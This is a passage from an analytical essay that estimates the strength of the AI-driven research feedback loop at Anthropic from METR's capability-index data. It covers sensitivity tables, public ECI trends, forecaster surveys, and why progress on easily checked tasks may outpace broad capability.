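A doubled pace can give a rough estimate of m, the response of research effort to one capability point. The calculation assumes that one AECI point is worth one ECI point, and that Anthropic's models gained 14 points a year before October 2025, the same as the best public models. With the paper's inputs, better algorithms contributed about 7 of these points. The calculation also assumes that growth in training compute supplied the other 7 and still does. At twice the pace, the models gain 28 points a year, of which 21 come from algorithms, so algorithmic progress has tripled.

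METR guesses that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 14 points, or about 11. Without those 11 points, algorithms would have added about 10 points a year instead of 21, so AI made algorithmic progress a little over twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, that speedup requires 3.6 times as much research effort.

AI also has to make up for the ideas that faster progress uses up. Halfway through the year, AI had contributed nearly 6 extra points, equivalent to a 2.4-fold gain in efficiency. With r at 1, sustaining the same growth rate at that higher efficiency takes 2.4 times as much research effort. Altogether, AI would have had to raise research effort about 8.4-fold.

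The models gained about 25 points from the middle of the earlier period to the middle of the past year. An 8.4-fold increase spread over those points is a rise of 0.085 per point in natural logarithms, or about 9 percent. The threshold on that scale is 0.15, and the loop strength is about 0.55.

The result happens to match the paper's 9 percent, but it covers all research effort, including experiments, whereas the paper's figure came from staff productivity. The table gives the response on the logarithmic scale as one assumption changes at a time.

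| Assumption | Response per point | Threshold | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.5% | 15% | 0.55 |
| Extra effort causes no duplication (λ = 1) | 6.5% | 15% | 0.42 |
| More duplication (λ = 0.4) | 11% | 15% | 0.72 |
| Pace 1.3 times the earlier rate | 4% | 15% | 0.27 |
| Pace 3 times the earlier rate | 11% | 15% | 0.69 |
| AI caused all of the acceleration | 12% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Algorithms supplied all of the earlier progress | 5% | 8% | 0.66 |
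| AI's contribution began only in October 2025 | 15% | 15% | 0.99 |

A doubled pace therefore falls short of the threshold under most of these assumptions, but it almost exactly reaches it under the assumption in the last row, that AI's whole contribution came with the most recent 14 points instead of building up over 25. This assumption seems extreme, because staff were already using coding agents before October 2025. But METR thinks that AI's contribution has been growing, so the current response could well be higher than the average. If progress had tripled and AI had caused all of the increase, both strong assumptions, the loop strength would be about 0.98, which also roughly reaches the threshold.

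These estimates are hard to reconcile with the uplift surveys. With labour's share at one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and even the twelvefold uplift that staff reported in October raises it only 2.3-fold, well short of the 8.4-fold increase in the first row of the table. AI may have made experiments much more productive, which the surveys probably miss, or the AECI may overstate the acceleration. The difficulty of finding improvements may also have risen more slowly than an r of 1 implies. If algorithms supplied all of the earlier progress, for instance, r is about 2 and the increase in effort required from AI is only 3.6-fold.

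METR's findings are therefore evidence that the compute-corrected loop strength of 0.11 to 0.19 is too low for Anthropic in late 2026, but much weaker evidence that the loop strength has passed one.

### The public trend

The best ECI scores have risen by roughly 14 points a year since September 2024, without a clear acceleration. If the loop were self-sustaining across the industry, the rise should be speeding up.

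This is evidence against a very strong loop, but the index isn't sensitive enough to rule out a moderate change. If the pace rose to 1.4 times its earlier level, as in METR's estimate from all developers' models, then after a year the best score would be 5 to 6 points higher than expected. The 90 percent interval for a single model can be almost that wide. Public scores also lag behind what laboratories have internally, and METR's higher estimate relied partly on models Anthropic hadn't released.

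A steady overall trend could hide an acceleration in algorithmic progress. Suppose that training compute and algorithms each contributed 7 points a year, and that growth in training compute then slowed until compute contributed only 3. If the total stayed at 14, the contribution from algorithms must have risen to 11, an increase of more than half. Anson Ho has observed that training compute hardly grew for a year, so this is a realistic possibility.

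Before these data existed, forecasters considered a large acceleration unlikely but possible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR study from August 2025 in which participants estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert put it at 20 percent and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) at 8 percent. Since ECI scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, the upper end of METR's range for Anthropic would be roughly such a tripling, three years early, though only at one company.

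Evidence on what AI can do without human help is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on the system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, report that models generally did better at optimisation problems than people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Favaro and Clark compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's choices beat the human ones 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

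OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute going to coding models is also hard to interpret, because it measures use. Agents could write a lot of code for human researchers and still be unable to solve the hardest problems on their own, so neither this figure nor the debugging results show how much total research effort has risen. The benchmark problems differ from those that arise when training a real model, and the results are hard to place on a common scale.

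### Acceleration on tasks that are easy to check

METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks. This matters because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, the feedback loop needs only narrow capabilities, so it can run even if broader ones lag behind.

In their model, algorithmic progress accelerates when the direct feedback from efficiency and the feedback through narrow capability add up to more than one. Broad capability accelerates only if the sum is still above one after adding a third term, which they call a superelasticity. It measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve, and it is negative if each gain in efficiency raises broad capability less than the last.

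Suppose the feedback adds up to 1.1 and the superelasticity is −0.2. Algorithmic progress accelerates because the feedback is above one. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing 26 percent faster. But each gain in efficiency then adds only 63 percent as much to broad capability as it did at first, so broad capability grows about 20 percent more slowly. In this case, progress would speed up on a benchmark of programming problems but slow down on a measure of how well AI ran a business.

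A lack of data could cause such a gap. Training with more compute might be enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms, while other practical work requires examples that nobody has collected. Cunningham and colleagues consider this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

How easily an answer can be checked also matters within AI research. An agent that rewrites code to make a model run faster can time the result in seconds and try again, while one that proposes a new architecture may have to wait for a large training run to find out whether it works. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help more with making inference cheaper or getting more out of existing models than with designing new architectures. Some of the easily checked work also has limited room for improvement. If code already uses the chips at 50 percent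 of their potential, better code can at most double the speed.

A laboratory could thus see rapid gains on its benchmarks for a year or two and then stall on problems that take judgement. McCandlish summarises METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself, which is consistent with this pattern. Evidence from outside the laboratories is consistent with it too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Slow adoption could also explain that result, so it doesn't show that the models lack broad capabilities.

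Narrow progress may also turn into broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers an algorithm that lets AI learn from very few examples and keep learning after release. Such an algorithm would help with work for which training data are scarce. In the model, the superelasticity would then turn positive, and broad capability could start to accelerate even faster than algorithms.
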